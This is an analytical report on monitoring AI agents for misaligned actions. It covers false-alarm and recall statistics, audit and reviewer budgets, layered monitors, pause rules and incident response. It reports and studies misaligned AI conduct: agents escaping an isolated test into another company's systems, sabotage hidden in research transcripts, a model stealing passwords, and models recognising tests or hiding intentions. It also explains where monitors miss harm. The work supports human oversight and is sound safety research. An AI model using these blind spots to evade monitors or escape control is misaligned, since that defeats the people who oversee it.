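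Clustering helps a little, but a monitor that halted the agent at every flag would still have stopped more than half of the harmless sessions. A stricter threshold, chosen so that only about one harmless session in twenty would be flagged, reduced the number of harmful sessions caught from 33 to 10 of the 38. Raghav also tried halting a session only when both the probe and a separate check of the text flagged the same call. With the same limit on false alarms, the best such pair caught nine of the 38, which is no better than the probe alone.

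Clustering among harmful actions is more useful to the developer. If a persistent model makes all ten of its attempts in one session, the monitor has ten chances to flag that session. If its misses are independent, the monitor will almost certainly catch at least one attempt, though perhaps not before the first harm.

### How much testing a claimed rate needs

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor flags fewer than one in 100,000 harmless actions, and has tested it on 10,000 harmless actions without a false flag. This result is consistent with the claim, but a monitor that flags one in 10,000, ten times the claimed limit, would produce the same result more than a third of the time.

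If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that n harmless cases produce no false flags is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when n × p is 3. So a developer that sees no false flags in n harmless cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 harmless cases with no false flags, or about 474,000 with one.

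Published tests are far smaller. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which scored sessions by the words in them, had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. But 825 sessions are only enough to show that the false-positive rate is below about 0.4%. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, as few as one flag in 500 might be correct. The same caution applies to GPT-5.4's precision of 100% on *PreAct-Bench*, because the benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical sequences.

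The customer-service study had less data. Only 21 of the runs used to calculate its error rates were successes, and we can infer from its figures that the detector flagged two of them. If we treat those runs as a random sample, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. If 1% of runs fail, precision could then range from 0.02 to about 0.35.

Harmless cases are at least easy to collect. A busy agent can produce 300,000 actions in ordinary use, and when harmful actions are this rare, the developer needs to examine only the flagged actions to find the false alarms. But the 3/n rule assumes independent cases. If the 300,000 actions come from 300 long sessions in which flags cluster, they provide much less evidence than the same number from unrelated sessions.

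The developer must also set the threshold before the test and repeat the test when the agent's work changes. When Raghav set the stricter threshold using the sessions that trained the probe, the probe flagged 29% of harmless test sessions instead of about 5%. A rate that took 300,000 cases to establish may also no longer hold after the agent's next software update. Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names from their combined detector to imitate an agent with entirely new tools, and its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

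### Why recall is harder to establish

By the same rule, a developer that wants to show a recall above 99% needs about 300 harmful cases, and the monitor must catch every one. The earlier claim required a thousand times as many harmless cases, but harmful cases are much harder to get. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, an agent would take about 30 million actions to produce 300 harmful ones.

The developer would also have to find the attempts the monitor missed, which are among the unflagged actions. If one missed attempt lies among a million unflagged actions, a random check of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if the developer found all ten attempts in the example and learned that the monitor had caught nine, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 55% to nearly 100%.

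Developers therefore have to rely on constructed test cases. These remain scarce, since each may need a realistic task, an opportunity for harm and a reliable way to tell whether harm occurred. Raghav's probe caught 31 of 38 harmful calls, a recall of 82%, but with so few calls the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 91%.

A larger set would narrow that interval but wouldn't make the cases more like real misbehaviour. For example, the word-based detector with the AUROC of 0.999 caught 76% of the attacks in the synthetic sessions that Abbasi and colleagues used for training and testing. When they moved it to AgentDojo with the same threshold, it flagged none of the 2,294 hijacked sessions, and its AUROC was 0.520, about as good as guessing. None of the detectors they trained on the synthetic sessions did better than chance on AgentDojo.

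The likely reason is that the word-based detector had learned patterns that came from how the training data was made. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones, so it helped tell them apart even though it has nothing to do with hijacking. AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either set, did much better on AgentDojo. This suggests that a monitor may generalise better if it judges whether an action serves the user's request. However, Meta had already evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, so its score there may be inflated.

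Even a seemingly irrelevant change to the test can lower a monitor's measured accuracy. Naagarajan and Streif found that the AUROC of their text-based signal fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they changed the model that played the customer. The signal from the agent's internal activity held up, but the developer would not have known which signal was more robust without trying the change.

For a misaligned model the problem is worse, because the developer has to guess what the harmful attempts would look like. The developer can instruct a model to misbehave in a test, but a model following that instruction may act quite differently from one pursuing its own goals. A model that recognises the test may also not show how it would otherwise behave.

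Uncertain recall makes the estimate of unstopped harms uncertain too. The interval for the recall of Raghav's probe runs from 67% to 91%. If the recall of the monitor in the example rose from the low end of that interval to the high end, the expected number of unstopped harms in a million actions would fall from 4.6 to 2.7. This range reflects only the uncertainty from the small number of test cases. If real attempts look different from the tests, recall could be far below 67%, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

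## How many cases must people check?

Developers usually set the alarm threshold to fit the audit budget, which is the number of cases that people or costly automated reviewers can check in a given time. They could instead choose what share of flags should be real and adjust the threshold until precision reaches that level. But while they can count flags immediately, they learn the precision only after people have reviewed them, and a reliable estimate may take months if real attempts are rare. A precision target also doesn't limit the number of flags, and a flag that nobody reads does nothing unless the software automatically blocks flagged actions.

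Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assume that whoever runs the agent sets a fixed limit on false alarms, and they look for the monitor and threshold that catch the most harm within it. In their tests, the limit is a false-positive rate of 10%. A rate is convenient for comparing monitors on one set of cases, but the number of cases a review team can read doesn't grow with the number of sessions. A 10% rate produces 1,000 false alarms a day at 10,000 harmless sessions a day, and 10,000 at 100,000 sessions.

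### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the agent in the running example takes its million actions in one day, and ten of them are harmful attempts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags about 10,000 actions. If each flag takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 833 hours, or 139 reviewers working six hours each. At a rate of 0.1%, the monitor flags about 1,000 actions, which 14 reviewers can check.

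| Flags a day | Reviewers at 5 minutes each | At 30 minutes | At 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 84 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 834 | 2,500 |

These figures count the reviewers at work on a given day. If the agent runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, having 139 at work each day requires a staff of 195.

Five minutes per case is probably optimistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a study of the main US food-assistance programme, cites a state where experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check only the income entries in a case, and about seven and a half minutes to check more of it. An agent's session may contain hundreds of commands and their results, and a reviewer who has to understand what the agent was trying to do will need longer.

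A higher threshold requires fewer reviewers but misses more attempts. If going from 10,000 flags to 1,000 lowers recall from 0.9 to 0.7, and the response still stops 80% of flagged attempts, the expected number of unstopped harms rises from 2.8 a day to 4.4. The developer needs 125 fewer reviewers but should expect 1.6 more harms a day. The smaller team is the better choice if each harm costs a few hundred dollars to put right, but the larger team is better if each costs a million. Hiring and training 125 people takes time, so in the meantime the developer has to choose a threshold that its current team can handle.

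A developer can stay within the budget by sending reviewers the 1,000 highest-scored cases each day, whatever the scores are. But the queue is then the same length even on a day when an agent takes 5,000 suspicious actions. If the developer instead uses a fixed score threshold based on ordinary days, a sudden rise in flags is itself a warning. The developer then needs spare reviewers or a rule for which flags to read first.

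Automated stages between the monitor and the person can greatly reduce the number of cases people must check. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system for watching its internal coding agents had analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 of them raised alerts that needed human review, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. Two people could handle the resulting seven or so alerts a day, even if each alert took 90 minutes.

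But a short queue is weak evidence that the agents rarely misbehave, because the automated stages may be discarding real cases before anyone sees them. A developer can always shorten the queue to what its reviewers can handle by making the monitor less sensitive.

The number of agents can also grow faster than the team of reviewers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a data analysis published by the research organisation Epoch AI, measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents by what it would cost at the company's public prices. If flags also doubled every month, 1,000 a day would become 10,000 in a little over three months. After six months there would be 64,000 a day, enough work for 889 reviewers. To keep the team at 14, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to a sixty-fourth of its original level. Spending is only a rough guide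 to the number of actions, and monthly doubling can't go on for long, but even a few months of it would overwhelm a team of fixed size.

OpenAI leaves most of the checking of external use to its customers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the monitoring does not routinely escalate flagged cases from this use to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the system supports it, the monitor can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staffing then no longer limits how many cases can be checked, but someone competent still has to read them, and a customer may lack both the time and the knowledge.

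### The highest scores or a random sample

With 139 reviewers, the developer in the example can check 10,000 of the day's million actions. The reviewers see nine of the ten harmful attempts if they check the 10,000 highest-scored actions, but on average only one every ten days if they choose 10,000 at random. A team whose only aim is to stop today's attempts should check the highest-scored actions.

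A team that reads only the cases the monitor scored highly never learns what the monitor misses. Its findings would be the same whether the monitor missed one attempt a day or a hundred. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to read a random sample of the cases the monitor passed as harmless.

A random audit also lets the developer estimate recall. Over 30 days, the monitor in the example flags 270 attempts and misses 30. If reviewers check a random 10% of the unflagged actions and recognise every attempt they see, they should find about three of the missed ones. If they find three, the developer multiplies by ten to estimate that the monitor missed 30 attempts, which gives a recall of 270/300, or 90%.

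That estimate is based on three cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 98%. Checking 10% of a million actions a day takes nearly 1,400 reviewers. With only 14 reviewers on the random audit, the developer could check 30,000 unflagged actions in a month and would probably find nothing. That result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one unflagged action in 10,000 is harmful. But one in 10,000 would be 100 missed attempts a day, while the monitor catches nine, so its recall could be as low as 8% even after a month in which the audit found nothing.

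Auditing whole sessions makes the work more manageable, because in the example the base rate per session is a hundred times the base rate per action. To audit 10% of the 10,000 daily sessions, the team must read 1,000, which at half an hour each takes 84 reviewers instead of 1,400. The reviewers also see each action in context, which they would often need anyway to tell whether it was harmful.

The team can also sample some unflagged cases more heavily than others. It might check 5% of the 10,000 actions that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and 0.05% of the remaining 989,000, for about 1,000 checks in all. Each harmful action found just below the threshold then counts as 20 misses, and each one found among the rest counts as 2,000. The estimate is right on average, but most months would turn up no harmful actions among the low-scored cases, and a single one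 would add 2,000 to the estimate. The method therefore estimates misses just below the threshold well but is very poor at estimating how many harmful actions scored far below it.

A sample of monitored sessions cannot include activity that was never monitored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, this began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had no active monitors for misaligned behaviour. If the company had been auditing a random tenth of its monitored sessions, the audit would have included none from those evaluations.

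### How large an audit must be

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to estimate recall and only wants to know whether the model is doing anything harmful at all. One confirmed case would show that it is. Suppose a pool of cases contains k harmful ones, the team audits a random share q of the pool, and reviewers recognise a share v of the harmful cases they read.

The chance that the team both reads a given harmful case and recognises it is q × v, so the case escapes with a chance of 1 − qv. If the cases escape independently of each other, all k of them escape with a chance of (1 − qv)^k. Therefore:

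chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − qv)^k

With perfect reviewers (v = 1), the formula gives these results.

| Share audited (q) | 1 harmful case | 10 harmful cases | 100 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 26% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |

A team that audits 1% of actions will probably find at least one harmful case if there are 100, but probably won't if there are ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten, the team has to audit about 26% of all actions. In the example, that is 260,000 actions a day, which requires about 3,600 reviewers.

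Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, use the same formula because they cannot measure every item in a large store. To limit the chance of missing a diversion of k items to β, they solve the formula for q and inspect a share q = 1 − β^(1/k) of the store. With β at 5% and k at 10, they inspect the same 26%.

The inspectors know that anyone who wants enough material for a weapon must tamper with at least a certain number of items, because each item contains only so much. AI developers can't rely on such a minimum, since a misaligned model may need to steal only one password. If there is only one harmful case, the chance of finding it equals the share of cases the team audits.

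Small audits do better against a tendency that persists. If a model makes ten harmful attempts every day and the team audits 1% of all actions, the team has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300 attempts made in a month. On average, it finds the first after ten days and about 100 attempts. If the team audits only 1% of the actions the monitor passed, and the monitor misses one attempt a day, the average wait is 100 days. A developer can learn from an audit of this size that its model is misaligned or that its monitor has a blind spot, but usually only after many attempts have gone through.

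### What the unflagged cases are worth

Chohlas-Wood's study helps show what a team gains by looking beyond flagged cases. US states sometimes make mistakes when deciding who receives food assistance and how much. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. Experienced staff can check cases before the money goes out, but states don't have enough staff to check every case.

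Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of using these reviewers, based on real cases that state auditors had checked for errors. With AI flags alone, a language model compares the documents in each case with the amount awarded and flags specific discrepancies for reviewers. With risk-ranked review, a statistical model ranks whole cases by their chance of containing an error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones first. With combined review, reviewers check the AI flags first, then the unflagged cases in order of risk. Of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation, 27 started at or above 6%. The table shows how many of those 27 each approach could bring below 6%.

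| Assumption about the AI | AI flags alone | Risk-ranked review | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents (main assumption) | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Flags only 60% of them | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| Flags all of them | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Can see fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| Can see nearly every kind of error | 27 | 25 | 27 |

When reviewers checked only what the AI had flagged, eight jurisdictions stayed above the limit. In Massachusetts, for example, the reviewers ran out of errors that the AI could detect. An applicant's undisclosed job doesn't appear in the documents, so reviewing more flags won't reveal it. Perfect detection of visible errors helped only two of the eight jurisdictions, while making nearly every kind of error visible to the AI helped all of them.

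A monitor for a misaligned model has the same weakness if some kinds of misbehaviour leave no trace in the data it receives. A developer might spend a year raising recall on the kinds it already tests for and gain less than it would from discovering one kind that the monitor always misses. The developer can discover such a kind only by checking unflagged cases.

The flags were still useful because they helped reviewers decide where to look. Among the jurisdictions that both approaches could bring below the limit, risk-ranked review required about seven times as many checks as combined review at the median.

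Several features of the simulation limit the comparison. Chohlas-Wood assumed the AI's accuracy instead of measuring it, and 80% of the simulated flags were correct, a rate no monitor could match when one action in 100,000 is harmful. The reviewers also checked the unflagged cases in order of risk instead of at random, which is sensible for correcting as many errors as possible but wouldn't give a fair estimate of what the AI had missed. Some applicants conceal income, but none adapts to the monitor as a persistent model might.

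### Reviewers make mistakes too

So far the reviewers in the example have recognised every harmful case they read. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of stopping an attempt is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%, and the expected number of unstopped harms rises from 2.8 to 4.2. A fall in the monitor's recall from 0.9 to 0.72 would have the same effect.

Reviewers may do worse because real cases are rare. A person who reads 72 flags a day from the queue of 10,000 will see a real one about every 15 working days, after dismissing more than a thousand false ones. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for target objects and found that they missed a larger share of the targets when few pictures contained one. Later experiments have replicated the effect. Reading an agent's commands is a different task from searching a picture, so the size of the effect may differ,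 but a thousand false alarms would probably affect how carefully someone reads the next one.

If the effect does carry over, a larger queue may not help. For example, if 1,000 flags contain seven real attempts and reviewers recognise 90% of them, they catch 6.3 on average. If 10,000 flags contain nine real attempts and reviewers, now more used to false alarms, recognise 70%, they still catch 6.3, so the developer would be employing another 125 people without catching any more attempts.

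People may still miss harmful cases when they have more time for each one. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave people 90 minutes per assignment. At 50% credence, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones. If v were 0.55, a team that wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten harmful cases would have to audit 47% of all cases instead of 26%. If v were below about 0.26, the team couldn't reach 95% even by reading every case.

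The detection formula also leaves out the reviewers' false alarms. If reviewers wrongly suspected 35% of harmless cases, then in an audit of 1,000 random sessions they would suspect about 350, probably all of them harmless. To estimate recall from such an audit, the developer would need a slower and more reliable check of every suspected case.

Like a monitor's recall, v is an average, so it can hide kinds of misbehaviour that reviewers never recognise. A v of 0.55 could mean that reviewers always recognise 55% of the kinds of misbehaviour and never recognise the others. If so, and the model misbehaves in only one way, the team has at most a 55% chance of finding the misbehaviour, however many cases it audits.

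A reviewer's recall may also depend on whether a case is flagged. Chohlas-Wood assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of real errors when a flag showed them where to look, but would succeed only half the time when they searched one part of a case without a flag. If reviewers of an agent's actions differed in the same way, they would confirm 216 of the 270 flagged attempts in a month, and in a 10% audit of the rest they would recognise an average of 1.5 of the three missed attempts. The developer would then calculate the monitor's recall as 94% instead of the true 90%, because reviewers would overlook a larger share of the unflagged attempts than of the flagged ones.

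Wrongly dismissing a flag can do more harm than never raising it. In Chohlas-Wood's combined approach, flagged cases were not searched again, while unflagged cases still could be. When the reviewers' success with real flags fell from 80% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that got below 6% fell from 26 to 24. An equal fall in the AI's detection rate reduced that number only to 25. A developer could send some dismissed flags to another reviewer, just as it samples cases that the monitor never flagged.

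Whether a second reading is worth the time depends on how the team chose the cases. Suppose the team can carry out 1,000 checks. In a random audit, reading 1,000 cases once always finds more than reading 500 cases twice, because the second reader sometimes only confirms what the first found. With v at 0.55 and independent readers, one reading catches 55% of the harmful cases and two catch 80%, but two readings cover only half as many cases. If the team checks the highest-scored cases instead, reading fewer cases twice may find more. For example, if the top 500 cases contain six real attempts and the next 500 contain one, two readings of the top 500 catch 4.8 on average, and one reading of all 1,000 catches 3.9.

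A developer can measure v by planting known harmful cases in the queue. If 5% of a reviewer's cases are planted, she reads about 72 of them in 20 working days. If she recognises 58 as harmful, her recall on them is 81% (95% confidence interval about 70% to 88%). Reviewing planted cases takes 5% of the team's time, but it may keep reviewers alert by making harmful-looking cases less rare. However, the planted cases reflect the developer's idea of what misbehaviour looks like, and reviewers may learn to tell which cases are planted.

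Automated help changes which mistakes reviewers make. OpenAI's investigative agent can save reviewers reading time by reconstructing the sequence of events before they see a case. But if the reconstruction leaves out the decisive step, a reviewer who relies on it will probably dismiss the case.

### The cost in computing power

Automated review is limited too, by computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models (inference), though it said the figure varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. If use of the agents doubles, the computing power needed to monitor them roughly doubles too. A company that can buy computing power for more agents can usually buy a fifth more to monitor them, which is easier than doubling a team of trained reviewers every month.

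Monitoring in layers would take fewer resources than having the most capable reviewer read everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system that begins with probes and ends with an automated investigation, which can refer cases to people. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. OpenAI also takes a random 5% of the cases the probes don't flag and sends them to the next layer, where a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.

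In a made-up example, a model reviewer that read everything would use as much computing power as the agents themselves. If the probes flag 10% of the activity and the reviewer also reads 5% of the rest, it reads 14.5% of the total and uses about 85% less computing power. The probes add little computation.

Like any series of checks, this one reduces recall. If the probes and the reviewer each catch 90% of harmful activity, and their misses are independent, together they catch 81% without a random sample. Adding the random sample raises this only to 81.5% but increases the reviewer's workload by nearly half.

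The random sample is worth reviewing mainly because it can show the developer what the probes miss. If the probes miss one attempt a day, the reviewer will find a missed attempt in the sample about every 22 days, and the developer can then look for others like it. According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes the sample because it is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

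OpenAI skips the screen for its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, and for the internal traffic of its coding agent Codex. Both go straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit gives the sensitivity of the probes as the reason. Presumably they flag so much of this activity that the screen would save the reviewer little work. If the probes flagged 90% of the traffic, the reviewer would have to read at least that much, and the probes might still have missed something in the rest.

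A model reviews the random 5%, so the sample can reveal only harm which that model detects. If the probes and the reviewing model miss the same kind of harm, the sample will look clean however much of that harm it contains. People would have to read some of the unflagged sessions themselves to discover this, but a small team can't learn much that way. One person who reads ten random sessions a day, at half an hour each, reads about 2,500 in a working year. If she finds no harm, and would have recognised any she saw, the developer can be 95% confident that the automated stages miss no more than about 12 harmful sessions a day out of 10,000.

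## What must happen after an alarm, and how quickly?

An alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it before the harm becomes permanent. If the agent in the earlier example has copied the other team's passwords but not yet sent them anywhere, an engineer can still delete the copy and change the passwords. The response therefore works only if:

time to detect + time to assess + time to stop < time to lasting harm

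Both sides of the inequality are measured from the moment the agent begins the harmful act. The response takes 30 minutes if the monitor takes 5 minutes to raise the alarm, an engineer takes 20 to decide that it is real, and the shutdown takes another 5. It will stop a theft that takes an hour but not one that takes 10 minutes.

These times help determine s, the chance that the response stops an attempt the monitor has flagged. Suppose that four of the agent's ten daily attempts do lasting harm within an hour and the other six take longer. If the response always takes an hour, the four fast attempts succeed even when the monitor flags them. With a recall of 0.9, the response stops 5.4 of the six slow attempts on average, so 4.6 attempts succeed each day, compared with four under a perfect monitor.

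### The hour in OpenAI's rule

In August 2026, OpenAI set time limits for its responses to alarms. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For likely violations of a critical security boundary, the pause rule described earlier then applies, and the paged teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false.

Staff can therefore follow the rule and still take an hour to decide on a pause. The full response may take longer, because the first half-hour starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be some time after the model acted. The rule also sets no time limit for carrying out the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the duty to pause as if it applied to every alert, but OpenAI's statement limits it to alerts of the highest priority and gives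 no deadline for decisions on less serious ones.

An agent that takes an action every ten seconds can take 360 actions in an hour. The rule suits harms that build up slowly, such as a model learning over days of training to cheat on its tasks. It can't be the only protection against actions that do lasting harm within the hour. A developer has to check those actions before they run, including sending data out of the company, deleting files that have no backup, making payments, publishing anything, and starting copies of the model on other machines. The developer also has to check any attempt to change the agent's own permissions or the monitor's settings before it runs, because it could prevent later alarms even if it does no direct harm.

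These checks slow the agent down. If 5% of actions are of these kinds and each check takes two seconds, 50,000 of the million actions a day have to wait, which adds an average of ten seconds to each of the 10,000 sessions. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless actions it checks, it interrupts legitimate work about 500 times a day.

In return, the developer can stop the fast attempts. A check in advance is based on less evidence, so suppose it catches only 70% of those attempts. The expected number of unstopped harms still falls from 4.6 a day to 1.8.

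The developer can also lengthen the time before an action does lasting harm. If the software holds outgoing messages for two hours and keeps deleted files for a week, a response that takes an hour is quick enough for actions that would otherwise need a check in advance. The two-hour delay would make an agent useless for answering urgent emails but would hardly matter for one that writes weekly reports.

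### When nobody can tell whether the alarm is real

Some alarms will still be unclear when the time for assessment runs out, so a developer has to decide beforehand what to do about them. Suppose its teams receive 200 top-priority alarms in a year, ten of them real, and can settle 70% of both the real and the false ones within 30 minutes. That leaves 57 false alarms and three real ones unsettled. Pausing by default would interrupt 57 harmless workloads and stop the three real attempts, which would continue if the default were to carry on.

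In this example, stopping one more attempt means 19 needless pauses. If each pause wastes $5,000 in idle computers, stopping that attempt costs $95,000, which is reasonable for a break-in but not for a model cheating on a practice exercise. This fits OpenAI's rule, which calls for pausing when in doubt only for the most serious alarms.

The example may understate the value of pausing, since real cases could be harder to settle than false alarms. An honest mistake often has a simple explanation that someone can check, but a misaligned model may act in ways that resemble honest mistakes. In a study by Shenoy and colleagues, people who had 90 minutes to look for sabotage in a research session missed 25 of 55 cases. A break-in usually leaves clearer traces than sabotage does, but OpenAI's teams have only 30 minutes.

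Someone with 30 minutes to clear an alarm will probably read the model's written reasoning first. Fortune reports that research, including some from Anthropic, has found that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives or goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Even so, an innocent explanation in the reasoning should not be treated as conclusive evidence that an alarm was false.

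A default pause can also fail if it depends on people to carry it out. As OpenAI describes its rule, the teams carry out the pause, so the activity may continue if nobody answers the page. A software timer that paused the activity after 30 minutes unless somebody cancelled it would remove this weakness. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends the same principle for automatic shut-off mechanisms, so that the system disconnects by default if the mechanism itself is compromised.

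### From the alarm to the restart

Computer security teams already have detailed guidance on responding to incidents in NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the third and current revision of Special Publication 800-61. It replaced a version from 2012, when incidents were relatively rare and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. NIST counts an imminent threat of violating a security policy as an incident, so an agent's blocked attempt to open another team's passwords would qualify even though it did no harm.

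The guide covers attacks on computer systems in general, and parts of it need adapting when the suspected attacker is an AI model. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which work on AI security would be most valuable. They ranked developing response frameworks and playbooks for AI third for cost-effectiveness, though it was not among their ten most important priorities. The frameworks would be tailored to AI supply chains and the ways companies deploy models, which implies that existing ones don't fit frontier AI well enough. Some of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell AI security services or monitoring tools.

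The password incident shows what a response plan has to settle, roughly in the order in which the questions arise.

**Severity.** NIST advises ranking incidents rather than handling them in order of arrival, because responders' time is limited. It suggests considering factors such as how critical the affected system is, how far the activity has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover. For an AI agent, a developer would also want to know whether the agent tried to conceal its actions and how many other sessions have the same access. The developer might wake staff at night if the agent had already read passwords, but leave a blocked first attempt to read them until the morning.

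NIST notes that an organisation's leaders may reserve high-impact decisions for themselves, such as shutting down a critical service. With only 30 minutes to decide, staff may not be able to reach an executive. A plan can let the engineer on duty pause any session or training run, and require an executive's approval only for withdrawing the model from customers. It also has to name a deputy for every shift.

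Before anyone deletes or restarts anything, the team should save the session's text, all tool results, the monitor's scores, the settings and the exact version of the model. With the same text and weights, investigators can later recompute much of the model's internal activity, even if nobody recorded it at the time. The records have to be stored where the agent cannot change them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's reason for continuous record-keeping is that the early signs of an incident may already have been overwritten by the time a company learns of it.

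**Related cases.** Responders should look for signs of the incident on other possible targets beyond the known ones. NIST warns that if they skip this search or do it superficially, they may underestimate the incident and leave it to continue elsewhere. In the password case, they would search for other sessions in which an agent opened files its task didn't require.

Ending the session may not stop an agent's activity if it has started background programs, created accounts or scheduled tasks for later. NIST separates containment, which keeps an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes whatever would let it resume. Responders may want to leave the agent running in a sealed environment to learn what it is trying to do. NIST cautions that this sort of delay can be dangerous with a human attacker, who may gain further access in the meantime. The same risk applies to a capable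 agent.

The team whose passwords the agent read needs to know at once, and so do other teams that use the model for similar work. NIST recommends deciding in advance whom to notify, including regulators, what to tell them, and when. The legal deadlines for notification are much longer than the time available to stop the agent.

**Conditions for restart.** NIST recommends that organisations remedy the root causes before they put restored systems back into use. If the agent opened the file because someone had set the wrong permissions and its task seemed to require the file, an engineer can correct the permissions. But if the cause is a tendency in the model's weights, the developer cannot follow this recommendation without repairing the model. Otherwise, it can only restart the model with less access or closer checks, and accept that the tendency remains.

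A developer that writes its restart conditions during an incident will be under pressure to make them easy to meet. It could instead require in advance that investigators have tested their explanation of the incident, that the monitor flags a replay of it, and that someone outside the project has approved the restart. A successful replay would show only that the monitor now recognises this form of misbehaviour.

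OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a plan with many of these parts. Staff assess whether an event is a safety incident, rate its severity, investigate its cause and scope, contain it and decide whether the law requires a report. The outline gives no response times, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether OpenAI would meet the time budget.

### Automatic circuit-breakers and graduated escalation

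Gruetzemacher distinguishes two ways of containing an AI system that is operating outside human control. A circuit-breaker is automatic, ready in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges use circuit-breakers to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear plants use them to shut down reactors. Graduated escalation is a planned series of increasingly severe measures. Somebody has to authorise each measure, and it remains in place until there is evidence that the threat is gone. (Elsewhere in this account of monitoring, escalation means passing a case to a more thorough reviewer.)

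Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene, because disconnecting them ends the problem. Graduated escalation is for a system that deliberately works against its operators. Such a system may adapt to each measure or wait for its operators to relax it, so they should remove the threat before restoring the system's access.

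When an alarm sounds, responders often can't tell whether the model acted deliberately or by accident, as with OpenAI's long-running model. A developer can pause the session automatically in either case, since a short pause does little damage if the alarm is false. The cause matters more when deciding whether to restart. After an accident, the developer can restart the session once it has fixed the fault. If the model may have acted deliberately, good behaviour during the investigation is weak evidence that it is safe, and the restrictions should stay until there is stronger evidence.

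The framework also has three severity classes. Class 0 covers measures that disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 covers restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as communication networks, and Class 2 covers wide-scale shutdowns of such infrastructure. Gruetzemacher considers only incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The password incident would therefore fall below all three classes, and most alarms from a developer's monitor probably would too.

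Gruetzemacher generally advises against circuit-breakers for Class 2 because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale if only one flag in 1,100 is correct. A developer can then let each flag trigger another automatic check, but not the shutdown of a data centre. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and says that the response should work even if they work poorly. With a monitor this inaccurate, only the least disruptive measures could meet that requirement.

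### One model, many copies

Thousands of sessions may run at once on the same model weights. If the developer confirms that one session misbehaved because of the model's own tendencies, that is evidence about every session, whereas one employee's theft of passwords would be weak evidence about the rest of the staff. Ending only the session that the monitor flagged leaves the others just as likely to misbehave in similar circumstances.

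Sessions running the same weights still differ in their instructions, tools and data, so they won't always behave the same way. For example, an agent without access to a shared computer can't open another team's files on it. The developer therefore needs to know what kind of situation leads to the behaviour and how many sessions encounter that situation.

Investigators can study an attempt by restoring the session to the point just before it and replaying the session from there many times, which they could not do with an employee. If the model repeats the attempt in 30 of 100 replays, the true rate in that situation is probably between about 21% and 40%. Investigators can then change one feature at a time, such as the wording of the task or the location of the file, to see what makes the attempt more likely. The results also give managers the kind of behavioural evidence that Redwood Research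 expects them to need.

Even if the model makes no attempt in 100 replays, it could still make one in as many as 3% of sessions that meet the same situation. With 1,000 such sessions a day, that would allow up to 30 attempts a day. The model may also recognise the replay as a test, particularly if the copied environment differs from the original.

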